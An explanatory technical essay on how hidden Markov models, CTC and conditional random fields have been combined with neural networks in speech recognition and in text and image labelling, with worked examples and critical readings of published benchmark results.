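The October 1987 tests were better but still uneven. Pallett explains in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that both sites now used the same scoring software and that their test sets shared 100 sentences. But the set for systems trained on the speaker's voice also included 40 sentences that the organisers had picked because BBN's system had made mistakes on them in March, which would have lowered BBN's overall score. Pallett gives typical figures for the best October results: 2.5% of words wrong, 2.5% added and 1.5% missing, a WER of 6.5%.

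Only in June 1988 did DARPA use the same test sentences, 300 from twelve speakers, for systems that had trained on the speakers' voices and systems that had not. Every site had to run its system once with a standard grammar and once with none. Pallett says that the organisers wanted to compare performance on identical material. The shared test makes the 1988 results much better evidence than those from 1987, though speaker-dependent systems still had the advantage of having trained on the speakers' voices.

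By then Carnegie Mellon had its own HMM system, SPHINX. According to LDC's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*, a note that comes with the published recordings, Kai-Fu Lee tested it on 150 sentences from the 1987 tests, including the March sentences for systems that had not trained on the speaker, the kind of material on which ANGEL had run. The university could therefore compare its two approaches on the same voices, and it pursued SPHINX. Raj Reddy, whose team had entered the rule-based program, co-wrote the main papers on SPHINX. Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989), in *The SPHINX speech recognition system*, reported 96% word accuracy with a grammar that left about 60 choices for each word, and 82% with no grammar, for speakers the system had not trained on. Kubala, Chow and colleagues (1988), in *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system*, reported a 1.4% word error for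 BBN's system with one of its three test grammars, after training on 28 minutes of speech from each speaker.

An experiment at BBN gives better evidence than the contests of why written rules lost. Carnegie Mellon's older system had a lexicon built with more than 150 rules for how pronunciation varies, such as whether the "-bia" in "Columbia" takes one syllable or two. It searched for words using numerical scores and penalties, so "rule-based" describes where its knowledge came from better than how it calculated. BBN expected similar rules to help its HMM, but when it added them, giving about two pronunciations per word, accuracy fell. A single pronunciation per word worked best. Schwartz and colleagues explain that their HMMs already had separate models for a phoneme next to different neighbours, and these captured the variation in finer detail than the rules did. Extra pronunciations also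 made different words harder to tell apart. When Carnegie Mellon removed the alternatives from SPHINX at BBN's suggestion, its accuracy improved dramatically.

People still put a good deal of knowledge into these systems. Lee, Hon and Reddy's *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* describes several ways of adding it to the HMMs, including models of how long words last. BBN's engineers had to estimate word probabilities from about 1,000 sentences, when IBM was using some 250 million words. They grouped words by hand, so that a sentence about one ship counted as evidence about every ship. They had also tried a grammar of written rules, which accepted only 65% of new sentence patterns. A statistical grammar accepts every sequence of words but gives some a low probability.

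### A neural network in place of the emission table

Real frames are lists of measurements, often 40 numbers, so a table can't list every possible frame. Early systems either sorted frames into a few hundred types or gave each state a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves over the measurements. Around 1990 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan developed another option, a neural network that classifies each frame.

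The network's output is the wrong way round for an HMM. It gives the probability of each state given the frame, P(s | x), and the recursion needs the probability of the frame given the state, P(x | s). Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(x | s) = P(s | x) × P(x) / P(s)

P(x) is hard to calculate, but for a given frame it is the same for every state. It scales the score of every path through the recording equally, so it can't affect which path is best, and the program leaves it out. The program divides the network's output by the state's prior, which is the state's share of the training frames. Engineers call the result the scaled likelihood.

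Suppose the network gives a frame 0.6 for silence and 0.4 for "s", and that silence makes up 75% of the training frames and "s" 5%. Dividing each output by the sound's share of the training frames gives scaled likelihoods of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for silence and 0.4/0.05 = 8 for "s". The frame is therefore ten times as likely under "s" as under silence, even though silence has the higher output.

The division can change the decision. If the previous frame was silence, the transition table above gives 0.8 for staying and 0.2 for moving to "s". With scaled likelihoods, moving scores higher, at 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 against 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for staying. With the raw outputs, staying would score higher, at 0.48 against 0.08. Using the raw outputs counts how common silence is twice, once in the network and once in the transitions.

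Engineers also raise the prior, the transition probability and the language model's probability to powers that they tune on spare recordings. This departs from strict probability theory, but the HMM's assumptions make it necessary. The HMM treats frames as independent given the states, but each frame typically covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so neighbouring frames overlap and the product counts much of the evidence more than once. With a power of 0.5 on the priors, the advantage of "s" in the example falls from 10:1 to about 2.6:1.

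Training the network requires a state label for every frame. Researchers usually began by dividing each recording into equal parts, trained a model on these crude labels, used Viterbi search to get better ones, and repeated the training and relabelling several times. Early hybrids could work well. SRI's *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems* reports that putting networks into a leading HMM recogniser improved its accuracy and simplified the model. According to Dinuwan, Gaussian mixtures nevertheless remained the most common choice until the mid-2010s.

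In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported that replacing Gaussian mixtures with deep networks cut the word error rate by 10% to 30% on various datasets, according to Dinuwan's summary. These are relative cuts, so a 20% error rate would fall to between 18% and 14%. The HMM stayed in place, so the gains came from the part that scores the frames. In 2020 a Sinhala study compared a Gaussian system, a deep network and a network that takes in a longer stretch of sound, all inside HMMs, and the error rate fell with each step. Dinuwan concludes that frame scoring was the only bottleneck in Sinhala recognition. But the comparison varied only the frame scoring, so it can't rule out the dictionary or the language model as other bottlenecks.

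### CTC training also sums over alignments

An end-to-end system uses one neural network, trained to go from sound to text, without a separate dictionary or HMM. Such networks are often trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006. The network gives each frame a probability for every label, plus one for a "blank" that adds nothing to the transcript. The program turns a sequence of frame labels into text by merging consecutive repeated labels and then deleting the blanks.

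Suppose the correct transcript of three frames is a single "s", and the network gives "s" probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, with the rest going to the blank, written "–". Six sequences collapse to "s":

| Sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| – s s | 0.504 |
| – s – | 0.216 |
| – – s | 0.126 |
| s s s | 0.056 |
| s s – | 0.024 |
| s – – | 0.006 |

The probabilities of the alignments that produce "s" add up to 0.932, and training raises this total. The remaining 0.068 is the combined probability of three blanks, which produce an empty transcript, and "s – s", which produces "ss". For long recordings, the program computes the total with the forward recursion, which is also used for HMMs.

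Raissi, Schlüter and Ney (2025), in *Right Label Context in End-to-End Training of Time-Synchronous ASR Models*, set the two calculations side by side. In simplified form, they are:

CTC: sum over alignments of the product over frames of P(label | sound)

Hybrid HMM: sum over alignments of the product over frames of [P(state | sound) / P(state)] × P(state | previous state)

Without its priors and transitions, the HMM formula is the same as the CTC formula except for the rule about which alignments count. Researchers have built this model, which keeps the HMM's alignment rule, and call it a posterior HMM. CTC resembles the hybrid even more when it is combined with an outside language model, because engineers at RWTH Aachen then divide its outputs by label priors, as the hybrid does.

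The main difference between CTC and an HMM is CTC's blank, which can mean either silence or that the last sound is still going on. The network can therefore output "s" at any point during the hiss and blanks for the rest of it. In an HMM, the state for "s" has to cover the whole sound. Raissi and colleagues argue that CTC's flexibility helps at the start of training, when the network's predictions are poor and a model that settles on a few alignments is likely to settle on bad ones.

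### Matched comparisons at RWTH Aachen

CTC systems and HMMs in published comparisons usually differ in much more than the formula, and may have different networks, amounts of training speech and language models. The RWTH study, from January 2025, removed most of these differences. Every system used the same kind of network, a 12-layer Conformer with about 75 million weights. Conformers combine the attention mechanism of transformers with layers that pick up local patterns. Each system learned from scratch from 300 hours of telephone conversations or 960 hours of audiobooks, and used the same type of language model.

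The variant that did best had extra targets in training. The sound of a phoneme depends on what follows it (speakers round their lips for the "s" in "sue" before the vowel begins), so the network had to identify the preceding and following phonemes as well as the current one. At recognition time the program ignored the two extra outputs. The study's results, in % WER, are:

| System | Telephone, Hub5'00 | Telephone, Hub5'01 | Audiobooks, harder test set |
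|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 12.8 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| HMM | 12.8 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| HMM with neighbour targets | 12.0 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| CTC, trained twice as long | 12.3 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| HMM, trained twice as long | 12.2 | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| HMM with neighbour targets, trained twice as long | 11.6 | 11.0 | 6.5 |

Raissi and colleagues write that their HMMs outperformed CTC in all experiments under similar conditions. Their figures support this for the variant with neighbour targets, but not for the plain HMM on telephone speech. On Hub5'00, the plain HMM tied with CTC after short training and was only 0.1 points ahead after long training. On Hub5'01, it did worse than CTC after both. The improvement comes mainly from the extra targets, at least on telephone speech.

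Whether the HMM deserves credit for the extra targets is a matter of interpretation. Its formula gives the probability of the sound for a known sequence of phonemes, so it can refer to the next phoneme. CTC and its relatives predict the labels from the sound, and if the probability of the current label depends on a future label, the probabilities no longer have to sum to 1. But the program that produced the 12.0% simplified the HMM formula by treating the three predictions as separate. It also left out the priors during training, because training often failed to converge with them. These shortcuts made it close to a CTC system with two extra training tasks and no blank. Giving CTC similar side tasks would show how much of the 0.8-point gain depends on the HMM.

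The study also weakened a practical objection to HMMs, that training them requires a long pipeline of rough segmentations and repeated realignments. On the audiobooks, an HMM trained from the start by summing over all alignments had a WER of 6.4%, against 6.8% for a similar one trained on frame labels from another system. The two were trained for a similar number of passes through the data (50 and 45, respectively). HMM hybrids can therefore use the simpler training that made end-to-end systems attractive.

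These margins are small and come from one laboratory, which had itself developed this family of hybrids. The gain was larger on the 300 hours of telephone speech than on the 960 hours of audiobooks. This suggests that information about neighbouring sounds matters less as training data grow, though two datasets are not enough to prove it.

### When the subject matter changes

Engineers often say that HMM hybrids cope better than end-to-end systems with unfamiliar subjects because their language model is separate and can be replaced. Raissi, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025) tested this in *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures* by training six recognisers on 960 hours of audiobooks and trying them on medical texts and on the cards and rules of the fantasy game "Magic".

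Real medical recordings would also differ in microphones and background noise, so the researchers used a speech synthesiser to read the new texts. The synthesiser was also trained on audiobooks, and they adjusted its variability until the recognisers made about as many errors on synthetic audiobook speech as on real recordings. In the medical development text, 8.7% of the words were not in the audiobook vocabulary. Each recogniser could use a neural language model trained on text from the new subject.

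Two of the systems were transducers, which resemble CTC but also take the labels they have already produced into account. An attention model produces the text piece by piece and looks back over the whole recording each time, so it involves no sum over alignments. Some systems output phonemes, and others output word pieces, fragments of spelling that range from a few letters to a whole word. The figures are % WER on synthetic speech:

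| System | Audiobooks | Medical, 2022 set | Medical, 2023 set | Card game, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM hybrid, phonemes with both neighbours | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| HMM hybrid, phonemes with the preceding one | 4.8 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| CTC, phonemes | 4.8 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Transducer, phonemes | 4.9 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Transducer, word pieces | 5.0 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| Attention model, word pieces | 4.3 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 4.9 |

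The attention model was best on audiobooks but fell behind every phoneme system on the other subjects. The two transducers differ by 6 points on the 2022 medical set even though both are end-to-end designs, while the phoneme transducer and the HMM with the same amount of context differ by only 0.3. Raissi and colleagues conclude that the choice of output units, the amount of context and the permitted alignments matter more than whether a system is a hybrid. The HMM that used both neighbours still had the lowest error rate on every new test set.

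The explanation is probably that the end-to-end systems learned more than sounds. A network trained on audiobooks also learns which words tend to follow which in them, and this internal language model biases it towards literary English. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the internal model and divided the network's output by it before applying the external language model. This is the same correction as dividing by the prior in a hybrid, but applied to whole label sequences, and it helps only to the extent that the estimate is accurate. Word pieces cause another problem because the frequent ones come from audiobook spelling. The attention model averaged 1.1 pieces per word on the audiobooks and 1.6 on the medical texts, so unfamiliar words were split into fragments in unfamiliar orders.

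The 6-point gap combines the effects of two changes, because the word-piece transducer also took its entire past output into account, while the phoneme transducer used one previous label. The synthesiser worked from phonemes, which may have favoured recognisers that output phonemes. The phoneme systems also need a pronunciation dictionary for the new words. Word-piece systems can in principle write words that no dictionary contains, but allowing this brought no consistent benefit. It cut the transducer's error rate from 15.6% to 14.3% on the 2022 medical set and raised it from 13.8% to 14.5% on the 2023 set.

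The strength of the language model also mattered. With a simple model based on counts of four-word sequences, the phoneme transducer trailed the comparable HMM by 0.9 points on the 2022 medical set. The neural language model reduced the gap to 0.3 points.

### Forced alignment and languages with few speakers

Forced alignment finds when each word or sound in a known transcript occurs in the audio. Subtitlers need these times, and so do phoneticians who measure vowels. An HMM-based aligner chains together the states for the transcript's words, in order, and runs Viterbi search through that chain alone. In the three-frame example, the best path changes from silence to "s" after the first frame, so the "s" starts 10 milliseconds into the recording.

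CTC is less suited to this because it accepts many alignments as correct, which also makes it easy to train. The sequence "– s –" is as correct as "– s s", so training doesn't push the network to label the whole length of the sound. The network can learn to mark each sound with one brief spike, whose position is a poor guide to where the sound starts and stops. An HMM has to assign every frame to a sound or to silence. This difference follows from the structure of the models, but how far the boundaries differ in practice depends on the network and on how coarsely it divides time.

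*How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (Bartley and Ragni, 2025) describes how HMM alignment made it possible to build speech recognisers for Manx, which has about 2,200 speakers, and Cornish, which has about 600. Modern recognisers learn from clips of 5 to 15 seconds, each with its exact text, but these communities had spoken dictionaries, with one word or short phrase per recording, and long broadcasts, interviews and readings with approximate transcripts.

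Bartley and Ragni trained an old-fashioned HMM with Gaussian mixtures on 102 minutes of dictionary recordings for Manx and only eight and a half minutes for Cornish. It recognised speech poorly, but forced alignment only required it to locate the words of an existing transcript in the audio. It aligned 70% to 80% of the long recordings, which the researchers then cut into short clips, giving them 18 hours of usable training speech for Manx and 39 hours for Cornish.

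The systems' results were closer on transcription itself. With 40 minutes of the Manx dictionary and a language model built from 4.8 million words of web text, the Gaussian HMM had a WER below 50% on careful speech, the low threshold at which Bartley and Ragni consider a system to start being useful. Whisper, OpenAI's large end-to-end recogniser, also got below 50% with the dictionary alone. After Bartley and Ragni added clips from the long recordings, Whisper was the best system on careful speech (14.66%) and conversation (31.30%), and a neural HMM hybrid was the best on read speech (16.41%). Each of these test sets lasts about 16 minutes, so small differences between systems mean little.

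The language model typically cut the HMMs' error rates by about 20 percentage points and those of wav2vec 2.0, a network that first learns from unlabelled speech, by about 2. It did not improve the error rate of Whisper, where the researchers could use it only to re-rank the system's best guesses. A community with books and websites but little recorded speech can therefore get more from its text with an HMM than with wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper.

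The Cornish experiment left out the language model and trained Whisper on the 39 hours of speech that the HMM had aligned. Whisper got 7.72% of words wrong on similar readings and 72.55% wrong on an interview. All 39 hours came from one reader, so the high error rate on the interview was probably due to the lack of variety in the training speech rather than poor alignment.

### The lead of large end-to-end systems

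Large end-to-end systems now lead general transcription, and scale is a big part of the reason. Whisper learned from about 680,000 hours of speech with imperfect transcripts from the web, roughly 700 times as much as the RWTH systems had. Wav2vec 2.0 learned from 53,000 hours of English speech without transcripts. With ten minutes of transcribed speech added, it got 4.8% of words wrong on the easier audiobook test set and 8.2% on the harder one, Dinuwan reports. This weakens the old argument that HMMs are the natural choice when transcribed speech is scarce, at least for languages with plenty of untranscribed recordings, or with close relatives that have them.

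On the harder audiobook test set, a Conformer system reached a word error rate of 4.3% in 2020 without an external language model and 3.9% with one. In RWTH's study, which compared matched systems, the best HMM hybrid got 5.1% on the same recordings with a neural language model, and the attention model got 5.0%. The gap between 3.9% and 5.1% can't be attributed to the HMM, because the Conformer system came from another laboratory with a different training set-up.

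End-to-end systems are also easier to extend to many languages, since they need no pronunciation dictionary. A dictionary is especially burdensome in a language like Sinhala, where one stem can take hundreds of forms and many of them never appear in the training data. Dinuwan judges that networks that output letters do better there than hybrids with a fixed list of words. But a hospital that already has a good medical dictionary can easily update the fixed list, and the RWTH results suggest that a phoneme system would adapt well.

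Dinuwan also writes that nearly all deployed speech recognition, including the Google and Amazon voice assistants, now uses transducers because they can transcribe while a person is still talking. That is a sweeping claim for a review of one language, but if it is even roughly right, the most widely used recognisers are still trained by summing over hidden alignments. Whisper's attention-based design does not use this sum. Neural networks have replaced the emission table, the dictionary and much of the language model, but transducers still use the forward recursion in training.

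## Text and image labelling experiments: neural networks with conditional random fields

Unlike a speech recogniser, a program that labels text has no alignment to work out, because every word gets exactly one label. The probabilistic model, a conditional random field (CRF), only has to score how well neighbouring labels fit together. Researchers can add a CRF to a neural network or remove it without changing the rest, so its contribution is fairly easy to measure. In 2015 and 2016, adding one raised scores by roughly two to four points on the standard test of finding names in English. On networks already trained on large amounts of text, it now adds a few tenths of a point at most.

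### Labelling "Ann May"

Name finders usually label the first word of a name "begin", any further words of the same name "inside", and everything else "outside". Suppose the text is just "Ann May", and a network gives these invented scores:

| Word | Begin | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2.0 | not allowed | 0.5 |
| May | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the program picks the highest-scoring label for each word, it labels "Ann" as the start of a name and "May" as outside the name, so it misses the surname.

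A linear-chain CRF also scores each move from one label to the next. Say the move from "begin" to "inside" scores 1.0 and every other allowed move scores 0. "Inside" may not come first or follow "outside", since there would be no name for it to continue. The score of a whole labelling is the sum of its word scores and move scores. To turn scores into probabilities, the CRF uses

P(labels | words) = e^(score of these labels) / sum of e^(score) over all allowed labellings

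Five labellings are possible here:

| Ann | May | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin | inside | 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.58 |
| begin | outside | 2.0 + 0 + 1.2 = 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.26 |
| begin | begin | 2.0 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.08 |
| outside | outside | 0.5 + 0 + 1.2 = 1.7 | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| outside | begin | 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

The fourth column adds up to 93.6, the normalising sum, and 54.6/93.6 is 0.58. "Ann May" comes out as one name.

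The learned move score determines the result in this example. If the program only ruled out illegal sequences and scored every legal move 0, "begin, inside" would score 3.0, still below the 3.2 for "begin, outside".

For longer sentences, the program computes the normalising sum with the forward recursion and finds the best labelling with Viterbi search, as a speech recogniser does.

Training raises the log-probability of the correct labelling. The slope of this log-probability with respect to any score is 1 if the correct labelling uses that score and 0 if not, minus the total probability the CRF currently gives to labellings that use it. If "begin, inside" is correct, the slope for "inside" on "May" is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. For "outside" on "May" it is 0 − (0.26 + 0.06) = −0.32. The move from "begin" to "inside" also has a slope of 0.42, so with a step size of 0.1 its score rises from 1.0 to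 about 1.04. Backpropagation then carries the slopes for the word scores into the network, which learns to produce word scores that work well with the move scores.

### Label bias

In *Conditional Random Fields*, Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001) proposed the CRF to replace two older models. A hidden Markov model must assign probabilities to the words as well as the labels, so it copes badly with overlapping clues about the same word, such as a capital letter and the ending "-ing". The maximum entropy Markov model accepts any clues. It predicts each label from the text and the previous label, and normalises at every step so that the probabilities of the moves out of a label add up to 1.

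That second property can make a model ignore its input. Suppose a program tells "rib" from "rob" one letter at a time, with a separate chain of states for each word. Both words start with "r", so each chain has about half the probability after the first letter. If the next letter is "i", the "rob" chain should become less likely, because "i" almost never appeared at that point in its training data. But the chain has only one possible next state, so all its probability has to go there. The letter has no effect, and the program always chooses the word that was slightly more common in the training data. Lafferty and colleagues call this "label bias". A CRF normalises only once, over whole sequences, so the bad match at "i" can lower the score of the entire "rob" chain.

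They generated noisy data from this example and trained both models on it. The CRF got 4.6% wrong and the maximum entropy model 42%, which is close to chance. The differences were much smaller on real text. In labelling parts of speech in newspaper English, the error rate was 5.69% for the hidden Markov model, 6.37% for the maximum entropy model and 5.55% for the CRF. Adding a few spelling clues cut the maximum entropy model's error rate to 4.81% and the CRF's to 4.27%. On this task, using overlapping clues reduced errors much more than curing label bias did.

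The CRF drew partly on neural network research. Léon Bottou described the label bias problem in his 1991 doctoral thesis on connectionist learning for speech recognition, and Lafferty and colleagues thank him, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, among others, for alerting them to it. They named a 1998 method by LeCun's group as the closest to their own. That method also adjusted all the classifiers in a sequence together, but it could get stuck at a poor solution, whereas training a CRF with fixed clues always reaches the single best solution. Putting a neural network in front of the CRF removes that guarantee.

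### Recurrent networks with a CRF on top

People had to write the clues that the original CRFs used. Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, fed their models about 341,000 spelling and context features for name finding alone. They compared a CRF, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a combination of the two. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. Theirs was bidirectional, so it read each sentence forwards and backwards.

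Huang and colleagues tested the models on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories labelled with four kinds of name that has been the standard benchmark ever since. The network alone had an F-measure of 85.17%, the CRF alone 86.13%, and the combination 88.83%. Adding the CRF layer to the network raised its score by 3.66 points on this test, compared with 0.54 on marking out short phrases and 0.15 on parts of speech. When they removed the hand-made features, the CRF alone did much worse, but the combination lost only 0.06 points on phrases.

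Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, dropped the hand-made features. Their network scored 89.15% without a CRF and 90.94% with one. They explained the gain by arguing that name labels follow a kind of grammar. "Inside a person's name", for example, cannot follow "beginning of a place name", and a network that labels each word separately cannot enforce such rules. Their CRF had no built-in list of forbidden label pairs and learned from the training data to give them low scores. Starting with word vectors that another program had learned from unlabelled text brought a larger improvement of 7.31 points.

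Single scores like these are less reliable than they look. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) retrained Ma and Hovy's name-finding system 86 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Its score ranged from 89.99% to 91.00%. Ma and Hovy had reported that their system beat Lample and colleagues' by 91.21% to 90.94%, but in the reruns Lample and colleagues' system had the higher median, 90.81% to 90.64%.

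So Reimers and Gurevych trained nearly a thousand network designs twice each, once with a CRF as the last layer and once with a softmax, which turns each word's scores into probabilities separately:

| Task | Designs in which the CRF did better | Median gain from the CRF (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 500 training sentences | 81% | 0.20 |
| Short phrases | 95% | 0.38 |
| Names | 91% | 0.66 |
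| All mentions of people, places and so on | 87% | 0.84 |
| Events | 38% | −0.15 |

Events are the exception because an event is usually a single word, such as "arrived", so its label carries almost no information about the labels next to it. *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Neural Sequence Labeling* (2018) found much the same for the other tasks. The CRF gave better results in every configuration for labelling names and phrases, but made no significant difference for parts of speech.

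The CRF helped shallow networks most. Adding layers improved the networks without a CRF but made little difference to those with one. *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017), the long version of the same study, adds that the softmax networks produced many illegal sequences. I think a deeper network can learn part of what the CRF provides, and the results for transformers fit this well.

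*End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (2025), a reproduction of Ma and Hovy's system, reports that the CRF layer raised the score on CoNLL-2003 by 0.35 points, from 90.83% to 91.18%. Reimers and Gurevych found a median difference of 0.38 points between two runs of the same name finder with different random seeds, so a 0.35-point gain in a single comparison could be due to chance.

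### Pretrained transformers

From 2018 most labelling systems switched to transformers such as Google's BERT, which first learn from a very large amount of unlabelled text and then adjust to the task. Floquet, Le Roux and Tomeh (2026), in *Diffusion-MF*, give the cleanest recent measurement of what a CRF adds to them. They ran each task with a transformer trained only on the labelled examples ("from scratch") and again with a pretrained one. They also tried a cheap alternative to the CRF, in which Viterbi search rules out illegal sequences but has no learned move scores. The figures are averages over four seeds, in %:

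| Task | Network | Each label separately | Illegal sequences ruled out | CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, four languages | from scratch | 92.60 | – | 94.68 |
| Parts of speech, four languages | pretrained | 97.78 | – | 97.75 |
| English names (CoNLL-2003) | from scratch | 69.72 | 73.75 | 78.89 |
| English names (CoNLL-2003) | pretrained | 91.80 | 91.74 | 92.11 |
| Chinese words and parts of speech | from scratch | 66.45 | 77.01 | 83.78 |
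| Chinese words and parts of speech | pretrained | 95.03 | 95.25 | 95.26 |

(Every sequence of parts of speech is legal, so there is nothing to rule out in the first two rows.)

Without pretraining, the CRF adds 2 to 17 points. The Chinese task gains most. It has only about 4,000 training sentences, and it needs 104 labels because the program must find where each word starts and ends and also give all the word's characters the same part of speech. About 10.6 of the 17.3 points come from the rules alone, and the other 6.8 from learning the move scores and training on whole sequences. With pretraining, nearly all of the gain disappears. The CRF is still 0.3 points ahead on names, but it is level with the rules alone on Chinese and very slightly behind the plain network on parts of speech.

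Pretrained networks still occasionally produce illegal label sequences. *De-identification of Privacy-related Entities in Job Postings* (2021), a study of detecting personal details in job advertisements, found that BERT without a CRF put "inside" straight after "outside" about 8 times per run, on a test set containing 426 names and other personal details. With a CRF it never did. The CRF also raised BERT's overall score slightly, though precision fell, and it helped an older LSTM system more. Someone who only wants legal output can rule out illegal sequences without any training, and a similar method works for programs that generate text.

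Some teams have left out the CRF layer. *LMN at SemEval-2022 Task 11* (2022), a competition entry, did so because of earlier evidence that the layer adds little to a pretrained transformer. Others have changed the problem so that there is no label sequence to predict. *Named Entity Recognition as Dependency Parsing* (2020) scores every possible pair of first and last words as a candidate name. Replacing this scorer with a CRF, with BERT underneath in both cases, lowered the result on OntoNotes, a large English collection, by 0.8 points.

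The CRF is also slow. Viterbi search and the forward recursion go through a sentence in order and consider every pair of labels at each word, which for the Chinese task means 104 × 104 = 10,816 pairs. Graphics chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, but here they can't process a word until they have finished the previous one. Floquet and colleagues instead use mean-field inference, an approximation that updates the label probabilities of all words at the same time, using the current probabilities of each word's neighbours, and repeats this for a few rounds.

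They need the speed because their system runs a CRF at each of ten steps. It starts with random labels and revises the entire sequence at every step, as a diffusion model does with an image. On names, the version with exact CRFs labelled 57 sentences a second, the mean-field version 274, and a version with no CRF 346. An ordinary tagger runs its CRF once per sentence, so the CRF slows it less. The mean-field system had the best score in all six settings, but most of the improvement came from the repeated revision. Adding the CRF gained 0.1 to 0.5 points when the system was trained from scratch and 0.01 to 0.03 with pretraining, and Floquet and colleagues advise caution about the small differences between pretrained systems.

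### Where researchers still use the layer

The largest recent gain comes from outside text. *End-to-End Markov State Sequence Learning for Auditory Attention Decoding* (2026) uses brain signals to work out which speaker a person is listening to, one second at a time. A second of brain signal is weak evidence, and listeners rarely switch, so neighbouring labels help a lot. A network trained on separate seconds, with a hidden Markov model smoothing its output afterwards, was right 84.3% of the time when it could use the whole recording. Training the network through a CRF, with the same assumed switching rate of one in a thousand, raised this to 92.2%. Letting the CRF learn the switching rate made almost no difference (92.4%), so the gain came from the network, which had learned to produce scores that add up well over time. Training through the CRF from the start reached only 89.3% because the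 labels changed too rarely, so the researchers first trained the network on separate seconds.

CRF layers also remain common in work on specialised text, often without a new test of whether they help. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025) adds a CRF layer to several pretrained transformers to label texts about drug use, citing earlier findings of significant gains. *DAMASHA* (2025) trains with a CRF to mark which parts of a document a language model wrote. It uses only two labels, which can appear in any order, so the CRF can help only by learning that neighbouring words tend to have the same author.

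*A Lightweight Hybrid Transformer-CRF Architecture for Multi-Type Bangla Medical Entity Recognition* (2026) compresses a 12-layer transformer with a CRF into a 4-layer one that takes about 6 milliseconds, 8.6 times faster, for a loss of 3.3 points. The larger model's F-measure is only 47.86%, on data where earlier work had reported more than 86%. The paper attributes the gap to scoring, because its own figure counts only complete names, whereas the earlier one counted individual words, most of which are outside any name. Counting words can mislead in English too. In CoNLL-2003's training text, 83% of the words are outside any name, so a program that found no names would get 83% of the words right.

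CRFs without a neural network have fared worse. *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition using GLiNER-BioMed with Targeted Dictionary-Based Post-processing* (2025) describes one team's work in a 2025 biomedical competition. The team built a CRF with hand-made features, which took a lot of effort and scored far below a pretrained transformer. Hand-written patterns for correcting the transformer's output were either too narrow or caused new errors, and the team settled on a dictionary for the most common mistakes.

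### Smoothing images

An image-labelling program gives every pixel a label, such as "tumour" or "healthy". Neighbouring pixels usually share a label, so a CRF can correct stray errors. Baxter (2026) describes the usual form in *DeepFlow*, with a "bias" score for each label at each pixel and a "regularisation" penalty for each pair of neighbours with different labels.

In an invented example, a neural network gives a pixel a score of 0 for "tumour" and 0.6 for "healthy", so its probability of being tumour is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or 0.35. Each of its four neighbours is tumour with probability 0.9, and the conditional random field subtracts 0.4 from a label's score for each neighbour that has a different label. The expected penalty is 4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16 for "tumour" and 4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.44 for "healthy". The scores become −0.16 and −0.84, and the probability of tumour rises to 0.66. This is one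 round of mean-field inference, which updates all the pixels at once and then repeats the calculation with the new probabilities.

Algorithms known as graph cuts can efficiently find the best labelling for CRFs that only penalise disagreement, which made these models very influential in computer vision and medical imaging. In 2015 a group led by Shuai Zheng built five rounds of mean-field inference into a neural network so that they could train the network and the CRF together.

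The U-Net, a convolutional network that combines fine detail with a view of the wider image, appeared the same year. According to Baxter, networks of this kind then scored each pixel so accurately that most researchers came to see the smoothing as unnecessary. Dropping it also makes the calculations trivial, since each pixel's probabilities follow directly from its own scores. The CRF's contribution also shrank in text labelling as the networks improved.

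CRFs are also still used to correct the predictions of trained networks. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) applies a CRF to trained neural networks that classify graphs, such as sets of linked documents. The CRF favours similar predictions for similar graphs, which helps correct errors that an attacker has caused by slightly altering the input.

One of Baxter's two arguments for bringing image CRFs back is technical. If the penalties are too large, mean-field rounds may not converge, or the gradients that training needs may not exist. For two labels, Baxter proves that the penalties between each pixel and its neighbours must add up to less than 2. In the example they add up to 1.6. Zheng's group set no such limit, and the problem might not have shown in only five rounds. Below the limit, training can calculate gradients from the final probabilities without storing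 every round.

That matters for large scans, because information moves one pixel per round. Baxter estimates that a 256 × 256 × 256 brain scan needs at least 767 rounds and 191 Gb of storage, and calls this well beyond current graphics chips. The figure works out as gigabits, or about 26 gigabytes, which a large chip can hold. But it allows only one small number per point per round. Belief propagation, the more accurate method that Baxter prefers, needs at least four numbers for each pair of neighbours, so the objection holds for that method.

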